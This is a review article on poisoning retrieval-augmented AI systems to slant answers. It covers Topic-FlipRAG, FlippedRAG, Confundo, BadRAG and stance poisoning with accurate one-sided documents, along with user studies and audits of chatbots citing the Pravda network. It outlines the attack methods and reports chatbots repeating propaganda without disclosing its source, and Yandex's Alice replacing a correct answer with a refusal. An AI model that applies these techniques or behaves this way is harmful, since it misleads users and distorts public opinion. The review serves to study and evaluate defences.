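Topic-FlipRAG first uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to edit a document that already supports the target side. The model extracts the main points from the list of questions and identifies which ones the document lacks or barely mentions. It then adds these points by swapping words, rewriting sentences and inserting short phrases. The edits may change at most about a fifth of the text and must keep its meaning close to the original.

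The editing model tends to soften the document's position, so Gong and colleagues instruct it to keep to the target side at every step. They found that this stops the text from drifting towards neutrality. If a round of edits breaks the limits, the program tells the model to make lighter changes next time, and if the edits were too small, it tells the model to make larger ones. The program keeps the acceptable draft with the highest average relevance to all the questions, as scored by a public ranking model.

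The attack then uses the same ranking model to help build and add a text of about ten tokens. The method resembles FlippedRAG's, except that each word must improve the average score over the whole list of questions. Gong and colleagues skip the imitation stage and assume that text scoring well on the public model will also work on the hidden retriever.

### What Topic-FlipRAG achieved

For the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote 40 questions on each ProCon topic, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. For each side of a topic, they altered the five documents least relevant to the questions. The retriever again passed three documents to the language model. For comparison, the researchers adapted three earlier attacks: PAT, a similar method called Collision, and PoisonedRAG, which opened each document with a question picked at random from the list.

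The table shows the results with Contriever and Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the figure for a "con" target and then for a "pro" target.

| Attack | Gain in top three (points) | Average change in stance | Change beyond the clean level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.24 / 0.25 | – |
| PAT | 7 / 4 | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.06 / 0.04 |
| Collision | 8 / 8 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 12 / 9 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.14 / 0.10 |
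| Topic-FlipRAG | 26 / 22 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.24 |

With Qwen2.5 as the generator, the extra change was 0.25 for both targets. With two other retrievers, ANCE and DPR, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.23.

Gong and colleagues' main figure is an average change of 0.5, but about half of that occurs without any attack. They measure the absolute difference between two answers, so a move in either direction counts. If a clean system answers "neutral" the first time and "pro" or "con" the second, that adds 1 to the total. FlippedRAG subtracts moves away from the attacker's chosen side, so its figure of 0.46 isn't comparable.

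Subtracting the average change without an attack is sensible, but the result still doesn't measure direction. Suppose four answers start at neutral and, with no attack, one drifts to pro on a second run. The average absolute change is 0.25. If an attack then sends two of the four to con, the average absolute change is 0.5 and the extra change is 0.25, although the answers have moved an average of 0.5 towards con. If the attack had instead sent one to con and one to pro, the extra change would be the same but the net move would be zero. The distribution of answers on binge-watching did shift towards whichever side the researchers chose, which suggests that much of the extra change was in the intended direction, but the averages alone don't show how much.

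The edits and the added text both contribute. In a separate test with Llama-3.1, the full attack raised the target side's share of the top three documents from 43% to 70%. The edits alone raised it to 51%, and the added text alone to 59%. The extra change in stance was 0.37 for the full attack, 0.10 for the edits alone and 0.12 for the added text alone. With Qwen2.5, the combined effect was about the sum of the two separate effects. An attacker free to choose the five most relevant documents would do better, with a share of 79% and an extra change of 0.44.

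In a harder test of this approach, Gong and colleagues grouped MS MARCO search queries into 29 loose topics of about 22 queries each. Queries within a topic had an average similarity of 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the ProCon questions. They took the worst-ranked passage for each topic and attacked the ranking model directly, with full access to it. The passages rose for 99% of the queries but reached the top 50 only 18% of the time, so a system that passes three documents to its language model would have used very few of them.

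### When the attacker doesn't know the question

Users may reword a question, and many chat systems also rewrite it before searching, for instance to replace "it" with something mentioned earlier in the conversation. So even if an attacker guesses the user's wording correctly, the retriever may receive a different query.

Copying the question into the document is much less effective under these conditions. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Contriever, where PoisonedRAG's documents opened with the exact question, the attack added 46 to 47 points to the target side's share of the top three results. In Gong and colleagues' tests, where the documents opened with one question from the family, it added 9 to 12 points. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues wrote new documents for each question, while Gong and colleagues started from the least relevant existing ones.

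FlippedRAG's success also depends on how a question is worded. When Chen and colleagues had a language model rephrase every question without reusing its words, the attack's success rate fell from 63% to 40%. PoisonedRAG's fell less, from 57% to 43%. Both rates remained well above how often a clean system's answers change on their own.

Topic-FlipRAG should work better on reworded questions because it prepares for many questions at once, but its experiments don't show this. Gong and colleagues test the attack on the same questions they use to prepare it, and they describe no separate test set. The results apply to an attacker who has correctly anticipated the questions on a topic, which is easier than guessing one user's exact phrase but still a considerable advantage. Preparing documents with half of each topic's questions and testing them on the other half would show how much of the effect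 carries over to new questions.

### Split documents and negative answers

When an operator splits a document into chunks, the text FlippedRAG adds stays in the first chunk, so it doesn't raise the retrieval ranking of the arguments in later chunks.

Hu and colleagues designed Confundo for systems of this kind. They trained a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write planted texts of about 30 words. During training, a program cuts each draft at a random point and scores both pieces. The model is rewarded for the better one, so it learns to write texts in which either piece can work alone. Training also rewards texts that still work when the question is reworded. The attacker plants one text per question.

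Hu and colleagues tested whether Confundo could make answers to ProCon questions negative. The search system split documents into chunks of 128 tokens, or about 100 words, and passed three to the generator. Without poisoning, 6% of Qwen3-8B's answers were negative. Confundo raised this to 60%, while FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG reached at most 10%. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

Hu and colleagues scored answers with a sentiment classifier, a model trained on Twitter posts to tell whether a text sounds positive, negative or neutral. The older attacks appear to lose most of their effect on this measure once a system splits its documents. But the classifier measures tone, while FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG aim to change stance, so the scores may not show whether those attacks failed.

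An answer's tone often matches its stance, but not always. If the question is whether the state should ban corporal punishment, "Hitting children is cruel and does lasting damage" and "Children thrive in schools where teachers talk to them instead of hitting them" are both "pro", although the first sounds negative and the second positive. An answer can also be gloomy and neutral, for example by reporting that each side predicts disaster if the other gets its way.

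Gong and colleagues measure sentiment and stance separately. They use the same Twitter classifier to measure the sentiment of their altered documents, but a much larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge stance. By this distinction, the 60% in the Confundo test is the share of answers that sound negative. The share that argue against the proposition is unknown, though it has probably risen too. In Hu and colleagues' example, the clean system's answer covers the benefits and dangers of AI for humanity, while the poisoned system's conclusion is that AI does not benefit humanity.

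The older attacks' low scores are ambiguous for the same reason. Hu and colleagues believe that the planted texts were either not retrieved or had little influence on the generator. A politely worded essay against a policy may instead have moved some answers to "con" without making them sound negative. Scoring the same answers for both tone and stance would settle this.

The Confundo paper includes tests with reworded questions and several chunk sizes, but only for planted false answers. Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success by only 7%, far less than it reduced the success of earlier attacks. Those earlier attacks were all designed to plant facts, so it remains unclear how well a slanted text of 30 words, or FlippedRAG's longer documents, would work if the system split the documents and the user also rephrased the question.

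Other attacks that seem to manipulate opinion also work on tone. Chen and colleagues include the open-ended versions of BadRAG and Phantom among these, since both change the sentiment of a system's answers without arguing for a position. A change in sentiment may be all an attacker needs when the subject is a company or product, because a hostile description can do harm without taking a side.

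## Can accurate but one-sided documents do the same?

An attacker can slant an answer without planting anything false. In stance poisoning, the planted documents all favour one side, but sources support every checkable claim in them. This gives the generator more arguments for that side to draw on. Stance poisoning adds new documents, whereas FlippedRAG raises existing ones in the ranking.

### Slanting answers with real news

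Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of this attack in *BadRAG*, alongside their refusal attack. The attacker collects real news articles hostile to a subject, filters them and builds planted passages from them. Each passage also contains a short meaningless string that makes the search system retrieve the passage when a question mentions the subject.

The researchers planted ten passages, about 0.04% of the corpus, and asked 300 questions on each of three subjects. ChatGPT then rated the sentiment of each answer from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as negative.

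| Negative answers, before and after poisoning | Donald Trump | TikTok | Chinese people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.5% → 67% | 4% → 84% | 0.2% → 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% → 72% | 3% → 79% | 0% → 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% → 53% | 3% → 76% | 0% → 17% |

When the planted passages were simply written to be hostile, only 4% of GPT-4's answers about Trump were negative. Xue and colleagues think GPT-4 recognised those passages as malicious but accepted material based on real reporting.

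The researchers measured sentiment rather than stance, and they did not vary the number of planted passages. They also don't report checking whether the passages were accurate, and condensing an accurate article can make it misleading.

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, had a language model write strongly one-sided passages on 452 contested questions, told it to stick to facts, and tested the results with an automated fact-checker. Among the claims the checker could settle, it supported 73% to 79% in the planted passages and 63% in genuine Wikipedia pages. The checker rejected over a third of such claims from Wikipedia, so it is clearly unreliable, but a filter based on it would remove genuine pages before planted ones.

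Wu and Saxena planted one, five or ten passages per question, and the answers shifted further as the number rose. GPT-4.1's answers shifted about as much as those of two smaller models. However, they measured success with the same embedding-based score that the attacker had used to choose the most extreme position. The score's rank correlation with GPT-5.2's ratings of 350 passages was 0.91, so it does track stance closely.

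### Accurate documents on 42 topics

*Factual Yet One-Sided* measures stance directly and varies the number of one-sided documents. It uses 210 questions, five on each of 42 topics. For every topic, the researchers used a language model to produce seven short documents in favour and seven against, based on material from ProCon. The 588 documents had a median length of 66 words, and none contained text designed to make the retriever select them. The researchers poisoned the corpus with documents from one side at a time, using two, four, five or seven per topic.

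Reviewers checked and approved 252 documents, three for each side of every topic. A document's claims needed support only from the ProCon passages that the reviewers received, so an error in those passages could go undetected. The documents also contain judgements that fact-checking cannot settle, such as one document's conclusion that voting machines with a paper trail are "the superior path".

The researchers express the dose as a share of the ProCon documents on a topic:

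poisoning share = n / (N + n),

where N is the number of ProCon documents already in the corpus and n is the number planted. If a topic has 30 documents and the attacker adds seven, the share is 7/37, or 18.9%. The researchers calculate this for each topic and then take the average.

The main generator was Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, which received the five highest-ranked documents. GPT-5 mini labelled the answers. For 45 of 50 answers from an unpoisoned system, its labels matched those that an author had reviewed. The table gives the stance scores (positive when pro answers outnumber con), with 95% intervals in brackets.

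| Planted per topic | Average share | Planted documents all pro | Planted documents all con |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 (+0.014 to +0.215) | −0.129 (−0.234 to −0.019) |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 (+0.124 to +0.335) | −0.197 (−0.301 to −0.086) |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 (+0.187 to +0.409) | −0.234 (−0.343 to −0.119) |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 (+0.260 to +0.483) | −0.325 (−0.429 to −0.215) |

At the highest dose, pro answers outnumbered con answers by 78 out of 209 in the pro test, and con answers outnumbered pro answers by 68 in the con test. The intervals for neighbouring doses overlap, but the score moved further with each increase in dose in both tests, with no sign of levelling off by seven documents.

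The researchers repeated the highest dose with four generators from other developers. The last column here is the distance between a model's two scores.

| Generator | All pro | All con | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.79 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.79 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.41 |

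Google's Gemma is the exception. Its score in the con test was barely distinguishable from 0, and it had the most refused or blocked answers, up to 18 of 210. The gap between its pro and con scores was only about half that of the other models, so it probably followed the documents less closely. It may also lean towards "pro" when nobody has poisoned the corpus, which could help explain the con score but not the smaller gap. If the two attacks affected it equally, its unpoisoned score would be halfway between the two results, at about +0.11.

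### How large was the dose, and how large the shift?

The 18.9% share, which may seem large for an attacker working on the open web, is calculated from the ProCon documents alone. It excludes 420 neutral Wikipedia documents, an average of ten per topic, and about 52,000 documents from the Natural Questions collection. The 294 documents planted at the highest dose made up less than 0.6% of the whole corpus, but that figure is misleadingly small because most of the other documents have nothing to do with the topics and would rarely compete for a place in the prompt.

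The number of documents an attacker needs depends mainly on how much relevant material already exists. The corpus had 1,478 genuine ProCon documents, about 35 per topic, with 738 in favour and 740 against. If a topic has 15 documents on each side, adding seven to one side raises its share from 50% to 59%. On a topic with 300 genuine documents, the attacker would need about 70 for the same shift. Seven accurate pages might therefore be enough for a local planning dispute but would make little difference on abortion.

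Measuring the shift also requires a score from before the attack. The main results have no such baseline and compare each score with 0. A separate test of answer quality includes an unpoisoned score of +0.043 for Claude Opus 4.8. Relative to that score, the highest dose moved the answers by 0.330 towards "pro" and 0.368 towards "con". The con attack was therefore slightly stronger, although it looks weaker in the raw scores. At the lowest dose, two documents per topic, the pro attack moved the score by only 0.072. The interval for that result includes +0.043, so the attack may have had no effect.

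The baseline is uncertain because the researchers took it from saved answers and had no record of which version of the model produced them. They report no unpoisoned scores for the other four generators. The difference between a model's two scores doesn't depend on a baseline, and it is the study's best evidence that the planted documents changed the answers.

### Why the mix of documents matters

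At the highest dose, the five documents in the prompt included an average of 1.7 planted ones (35%) in the pro test and 1.4 (28%) in the con test, well above the 18.9% share. Wu and Saxena cite earlier research in which retrievers tended to favour text written by language models, which could help explain the difference.

Most of the documents in the prompt were still genuine, but a few extra on one side can tip an evenly divided set. If the other 3.3 documents in the pro test were evenly divided, the generator received about 3.4 in favour and 1.6 against. The instructions told it to answer in three to five sentences, base every claim on the documents and never call them insufficient. An answer that short has little room for the side with fewer documents, and the generator could not add the missing arguments from its training without breaking the instructions.

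*Factual Yet One-Sided* also suggests that the balance of sides matters more than the number of planted documents. In the con test, the researchers compared two ways of choosing the five documents. The method that avoided repetition let in 0.90 planted documents on average, and its answers scored −0.148. The method that aimed for equal numbers from each side let in slightly more, 0.99, but its answers were more balanced, scoring +0.038.

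A generator could in principle resist by giving more weight to better evidence. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested whether models do this, using real web pages on questions such as whether the artificial sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded which side it took. They repeated this with many pairs to measure how often the model sided with each paragraph.

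Relevance to the question made the biggest difference. Adding a line that identified the question as the page's subject substantially raised a paragraph's win rate. Scientific references, a confident tone and extra information had little effect or made a paragraph less likely to win. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old, and newer ones may judge evidence better. If they don't, relevance helps a short document written for one question both to get into the prompt and to win there.

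Repetition can also sway models. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), researchers gave models conflicting tables of facts, such as one from a government registry and two from social media accounts. In another version, the same account supplied both social media tables, so the second added no independent support. The repetition still distorted the models' usual ranking of sources. Instructing Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition weakened this effect but didn't remove it.

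In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, the generator could not make such a judgement because it received only the body of each document, without a title or publisher to show that several came from the same source.

### Is this different from advocacy?

Campaigners, public relations firms and companies also publish accurate but one-sided material to influence people. If their pages reach a search system's prompt, the answer can shift just as it does in an attack. Intent, concealment, coordination and volume are possible tests for telling poisoning from advocacy, and three cases about aspartame show where each test fails.

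One of these three cases is real. Wan and colleagues collected a Reuters report that quotes the International Sweeteners Association, a trade body, criticising a cancer agency's review of aspartame. The other two are invented. In the first, a manufacturer writes seven accurate articles defending aspartame and publishes them on seven health sites that appear unrelated. In the second, 200 bloggers read about a study that links aspartame to cancer, and each independently writes an accurate post about it.

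| Criterion | Trade body in Reuters | Manufacturer's seven sites | 200 bloggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to influence readers | Yes | Yes | Some of them |
| Concealment | No | Yes | No |
| Coordination | Yes, among its members | Only with itself | No |
| High volume | No | No | Yes |

The manufacturer and the trade body both want to change readers' minds, so intent doesn't distinguish them. Testing for an intent to influence AI answers doesn't help much either, because a health agency that uses the public's own question as a heading may want search systems to find its page, and PoisonedRAG relies on the same technique. Operators also can't observe intent. If someone unknowingly republished the manufacturer's articles on another website, the copies would slant answers just as much as the originals.

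Coordination is normal in politics and business. A rule against it would catch patients' charities that agreed on a joint campaign, but could miss a single author with seven websites.

Judging by volume gives the worst result here, because it flags the bloggers and misses the manufacturer. Many documents may favour one side simply because many people hold that view. A fixed limit would also fail on obscure subjects, where two or three pages might outnumber everything else.

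Concealment is the only one of the four that applies to the manufacturer alone. But it would also count against a whistleblower who publishes anonymously for fear of losing a job. And openness on a web page may not help the person who asks the question. If the system passes on only the text, as in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, the generator receives nothing that distinguishes a signed press release from a disguised one.

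Wu and Saxena define the threat as a "covert, unauthorized" change in the viewpoints that the system retrieves. This definition suits a company's internal knowledge base, where somebody decides which documents belong. Nobody authorises what people publish on the web, so there the definition depends only on concealment.

A narrower test for concealment fits these cases better, which is whether one party is posing as several independent sources. Each of the manufacturer's articles is accurate, but together they give a false impression of how many people have reached the same conclusion. The anonymous whistleblower creates no such impression. This test still leaves out a rich organisation that openly publishes hundreds of accurate pages and dominates the results. Calling that an attack seems wrong, but the reader still gets a slanted answer, and the operator has the same reason to correct it.

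### Should both sides get equal space?

*Factual Yet One-Sided* treats a score of 0, meaning equal numbers of pro and con answers, as the goal. This looks natural because the ProCon material is almost evenly divided, but that split reflects ProCon's for-and-against format, not the strength of the evidence.

In one of Wu and Saxena's examples, a user asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. A clean system reports an established safety record backed by extensive trials. The poisoned system calls the vaccine generally safe but adds that some experts are concerned about persistent fatigue and long-term side effects. An operator who required equal space for both sides could produce a similarly misleading answer, or a worse one, without any attacker.

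Wu and Saxena avoid this by comparing each answer with the one the system gave before the attack, so they don't have to assume what is neutral. But this makes the earlier answer the standard, whatever its faults. If an industry had already filled the web with favourable pages, a hidden campaign that restored the balance would count as an attack, while the original slant would not.

They also expect accurate documents to work poorly on settled questions, because there are few accurate ways to depart from a strong consensus. Their evidence is indirect. The attack had less effect on two other sets of questions, but those were narrower, not more settled. They also list vaccine safety among "genuinely contested" subjects, despite the clean answer in their own example. A true report that some adolescents felt tired after a vaccination can suggest a danger that large trials did not find.

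The right standard depends on the question. Whether the vaccine causes lasting fatigue is a matter of evidence, so each view should get space in proportion to the research supporting it. Whether schools should require the vaccine also involves personal freedom and public health, and an answer can fairly present both sides even if the safety question is settled.

Giving each side space in proportion to its evidence requires someone to judge that evidence. Counting documents is not enough, because seven articles may all report the same study. The generators that Wan and colleagues tested would also have been poor judges, since scientific references in a document did little to make them favour it.

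## Do slanted answers change readers' minds, and has this happened on public systems?

The experiments on opinion manipulation measure what a system writes, which matters much less if nobody believes it. FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG therefore also asked people for their opinions after they had used a poisoned system. Both studies were small, but in each, people who had used the poisoned system were closer to the attacker's side.

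### Two studies of readers

Chen and colleagues built a simple question-answering service and split 54 participants into two groups of 27. The control group used the service before the researchers attacked it by altering documents on three contested topics, and the other group used it afterward. Participants didn't know the purpose of the experiment and couldn't talk to one another. After using the service, they rated their support on each topic from 1 to 7.

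Gong and colleagues also compared two groups of 27 college students on two topics. Each student used the system for three rounds per topic, to imitate how people research a subject, and then gave a rating on a seven-point scale. Gong and colleagues report these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table shows them converted back to seven points.

| Study | Topic | Attacker's side | Clean system | Poisoned system | Difference |
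|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Genetically modified organisms | pro | 4.88 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
| Chen and colleagues | Corporate income tax | con | 3.59 | 2.70 | −0.89 |
| Chen and colleagues | Medical aid in dying | con | 4.70 | 2.66 | −2.04 |
| Gong and colleagues | Becoming vegetarian | pro | 3.70 | 4.66 | +0.96 |
| Gong and colleagues | Colonising space | con | 5.56 | 4.54 | −1.02 |

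All five differences are in the direction the attacker wanted. On medical aid in dying and vegetarianism, the two groups' averages fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, 4. The students who used the poisoned system still supported space colonisation on average, but less strongly than the other group.

For each of the three topics, Chen and colleagues used a t-test to check whether the difference between two group averages was larger than chance would usually produce. All three differences passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Their means and standard deviations give 95% intervals for the differences of about 0.04 to 1.3 points for genetically modified organisms, 0.2 to 1.6 for corporate tax and 1.1 to 3.0 for medical aid in dying. The result for genetically modified organisms is fragile, because its p-value of about 0.04 would fail the stricter threshold that statisticians often apply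 when a study runs three tests.

Gong and colleagues report group averages but no significance test. With 27 people per group, a one-point difference would be clearly significant if the ratings varied as little as those on genetically modified organisms in the other study, but borderline if they varied as much as that study's ratings on medical aid in dying.

Chen and colleagues describe their result as a 20% shift in "user cognition". They don't show the calculation, but the average difference across the three topics is 1.2 points, which is 20% of the scale's six-point range. The figure doesn't mean that one reader in five changed sides. It also depends heavily on one topic, which had a 34% shift, compared with 11% and 15% for the other two.

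### What the user studies leave open

Both teams asked for opinions only after people had used the system, and neither describes assigning people to the groups at random. If the groups already disagreed about assisted dying, part of the two-point gap would not be due to the attack. Without starting opinions, it is also impossible to tell whose views changed. A few undecided people may have changed their views a lot while those with firm views kept theirs, or everyone may have shifted a little.

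Participants gave their ratings right after the session, so the study did not measure whether the effect lasted. Chen and colleagues then told all participants about the attack, as their ethics rules required. After that explanation, a later survey of the same people could not have isolated the lasting effect of the slanted answers.

Neither study compared answers that displayed their sources with answers that didn't. Readers may discount an answer if they see that every source comes from a campaign group, but they may never look at the sources. The researchers also didn't show anyone the same arguments in an ordinary article, so the results don't show whether it mattered that an AI system had written them.

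The choice of topics could also make the attack look more effective than it is. FlippedRAG moved about 41% of answers in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, but they don't report how far the answers moved on the three topics they chose for participants to ask about in the user study. If they picked topics where the attack had worked, the average effect on readers across all topics would be smaller than the study found.

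Stronger evidence comes from an older study of search engines, which Chen and colleagues cite as a reason to worry about slanted results. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants gave their preferences before and after seeing search results. Rankings that favoured one candidate raised the number of people who intended to vote for that candidate by 20% or more. This is a relative increase in supporters, so it isn't comparable with the 20% in the FlippedRAG study.

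The experiments make it more plausible that changing the order of genuine sources can change opinions, as FlippedRAG tries to do. But the participants read the web pages themselves and had not yet chosen a candidate, so the result may not carry over to AI summaries or to people who have already made up their minds.

### The Pravda network in chatbot answers

Outside the laboratory, researchers have paid most attention to the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested how often chatbots repeat the network's claims (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025).

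The network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year, but hardly anyone seems to read them. One of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concludes that the articles are really meant for search engines and AI systems. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, found that the network also uses search engine optimisation to raise its pages in search results.

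NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as an attempt to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.55%) repeated the claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither. Donald Trump's app Truth Social had never been available in Ukraine, but when asked why the Ukrainian president had banned it, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

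These answers show a false claim spreading, the first kind of goal a poisoner might have, not a refusal or a change of side. It is much less certain how many of them the network caused. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda story containing a false claim, and some of those answers debunked it, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a false claim had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. But the network copies its claims from other outlets, so the chatbots may also have found them there.

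The 33% figure also depends on the method. A third of the prompts deliberately sought misinformation, some with instructions for bypassing the chatbots' safeguards. An answer that repeated a claim but urged caution still counted as misinformation. Someone asking a neutral question would probably encounter these claims less often.

In the same month, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported finding Pravda material in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The chatbots didn't mention the network's links to Russia, even when their sources included reports about those links. The researchers also looked for citations of the network on Wikipedia, which would give its claims a second route into AI answers.

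### Gaps in coverage or deliberate steering?

Seven months after NewsGuard's audit, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published a reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They argue that chatbots cite the network mainly in "data voids", which are subjects on which a search finds little credible material. The title's other term, "LLM grooming", means flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will learn it or retrieve it.

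In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. They ran four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, producing 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

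All 34 citations came from the narrower questions:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Matched to obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Broad and widely debunked | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues would have expected citations in answers to broad questions too if the network had influenced the chatbots generally. But their evidence is limited because the 416 answers came from asking 13 questions repeatedly, so one unusual question could account for up to 32 answers.

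Repeating a false claim and retrieving a Pravda page also appear to be largely separate problems. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Only four of the 21 answers used a Pravda link to support the claim. The researchers could not rule out that the other 17 relied on different websites, training data or invention.

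The 33% and 5% figures could both be accurate, because the two teams used different questions and chatbots, and NewsGuard included prompts that tried to get round safeguards. Small changes in wording could also matter. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, whereas the version in Alyukov and colleagues' appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), asked whether he had, and produced no references to Pravda.

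In an informal test that UTS (2025) published that November, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the Truth Social claim and another of NewsGuard's examples, and linked to fact-checkers. The audit may have changed the results, since reporters who covered it also filled the gap in coverage. Developers may also have improved their filters in the meantime. The test was too small to tell these explanations apart.

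Deliberate steering can exploit data voids, because a planted document has little to outrank on a neglected subject. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be trying to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Lawfare treats some cases as accidental and others as deliberate.

Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets gaps, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps without aiming at them. There is better evidence for how the network's pages get into answers than for why the network exists. NewsGuard supports its claim of intent with a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist, who said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remarks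 show that somebody hoped to do this, but not that the people who run the network built it for that purpose.

### Tests from 2026

Demos, a British think tank, studied a different Russian outlet, which calls itself the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Euronews covered the study in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded the outlet in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it.

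The researchers wrote questions in English, French and German about 50 of the outlet's narratives and collected 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that 16.6% of answers used the outlet's material in a way that could spread its claims, 30.9% discussed the subject without disclosing where the information came from, and 52% rejected the claims. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini used an article from the outlet to answer a question about an unfounded story that Ukraine was putting soldiers' remains into meat products.

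Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will retrieve it. Its study shows that planted claims reached answers, but not necessarily answers the public would see. OpenAI said the model Demos tested was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT, and that it had since retired the model.

The Global Disinformation Index examined subjects with little or no mainstream coverage in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of another 128. These rates are far higher than the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, but they support the same explanation. They apply only to questions that fall into a data void and don't measure how often people ask such questions.

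A test by the German broadcaster NDR found far fewer Pravda citations. NDR studied the network's German site, which had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots named the network as a source in two of NDR's 30 queries, or about 7%. With so few queries, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 21%, so the result is consistent with the 8% in the *Misinformation Review* study.

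Audits use questions that researchers chose, but website traffic gives some idea of what real users encounter. Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned Russian and pro-Kremlin sites between October and December 2025, according to 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. Claude supplied almost 10% of the referrals to News Pravda, one of the smaller sites. The traffic data can't show whether the chatbots had given those visitors a false answer or a debunking, and nobody knows how many people read an answer without clicking.

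None of these tests shows that planted pages changed the side a public chatbot takes on a contested question. To show this, researchers would need to know how the chatbot would have answered without the pages. In a laboratory they can find out by running the system on a clean corpus, but they can't remove the Pravda network from the web and ask ChatGPT again. Older answers are a poor substitute because the model and the news may both have changed since.

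### Agents that search repeatedly

A research agent, which runs a series of searches before it writes a report, gives an attacker several chances to get a page retrieved. If each search had an independent 20% chance of returning a planted page, ten searches would have an 89% chance of returning it at least once. But the agent would also collect more genuine material, so one planted page might influence the report less than it would influence an answer based on five passages.

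Extra searching may not help on a subject with little coverage, because an agent that looks for a second source could find the same story on another of the network's 150 sites and treat it as confirmation. Topic-FlipRAG's documents cover many questions on one subject, so they might also work against an agent that rewords its searches, but Gong and colleagues tested single answers, not research reports.

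The OTora attack shows that a page an agent finds during a task can slow the agent down. The agent's final answer stays correct, so the attack isn't evidence that such a page can plant a claim, change a stance or suppress an answer.

### Why jamming would be hard to recognise

None of the public cases described here is a confirmed case of jamming, and the audits were not designed to find one. The auditors start with a known false claim and check whether it appears in the answers, but a jammed answer contains no such claim. To detect jamming, an auditor would have to suspect that information was missing and know which question should have produced it. If a restaurant used jamming to hide its bad reviews, nobody outside the business might have a reason to check.

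A safety audit can even count a jammed answer as a good result. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, June 2024) classed refusals, which made up 144 of 570 answers, as "No Misinformation". This makes sense in an audit of false claims, because a refusal doesn't spread them, but it would give a fully jammed chatbot a perfect score. NewsGuard's March 2025 audit listed non-responses separately, at 18%, but did not try to establish their cause.

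Some refusals have causes other than poisoning but look the same to the user. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit in which Policy Genome, a Ukrainian research initiative, asked six chatbots questions about Russian disinformation on the war. Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex, refused 86% of the questions in English. In one case, a video shows it giving a correct answer about the Bucha massacre and then replacing it with a refusal. Policy Genome treats this as censorship by the system itself, not as the work of planted pages.

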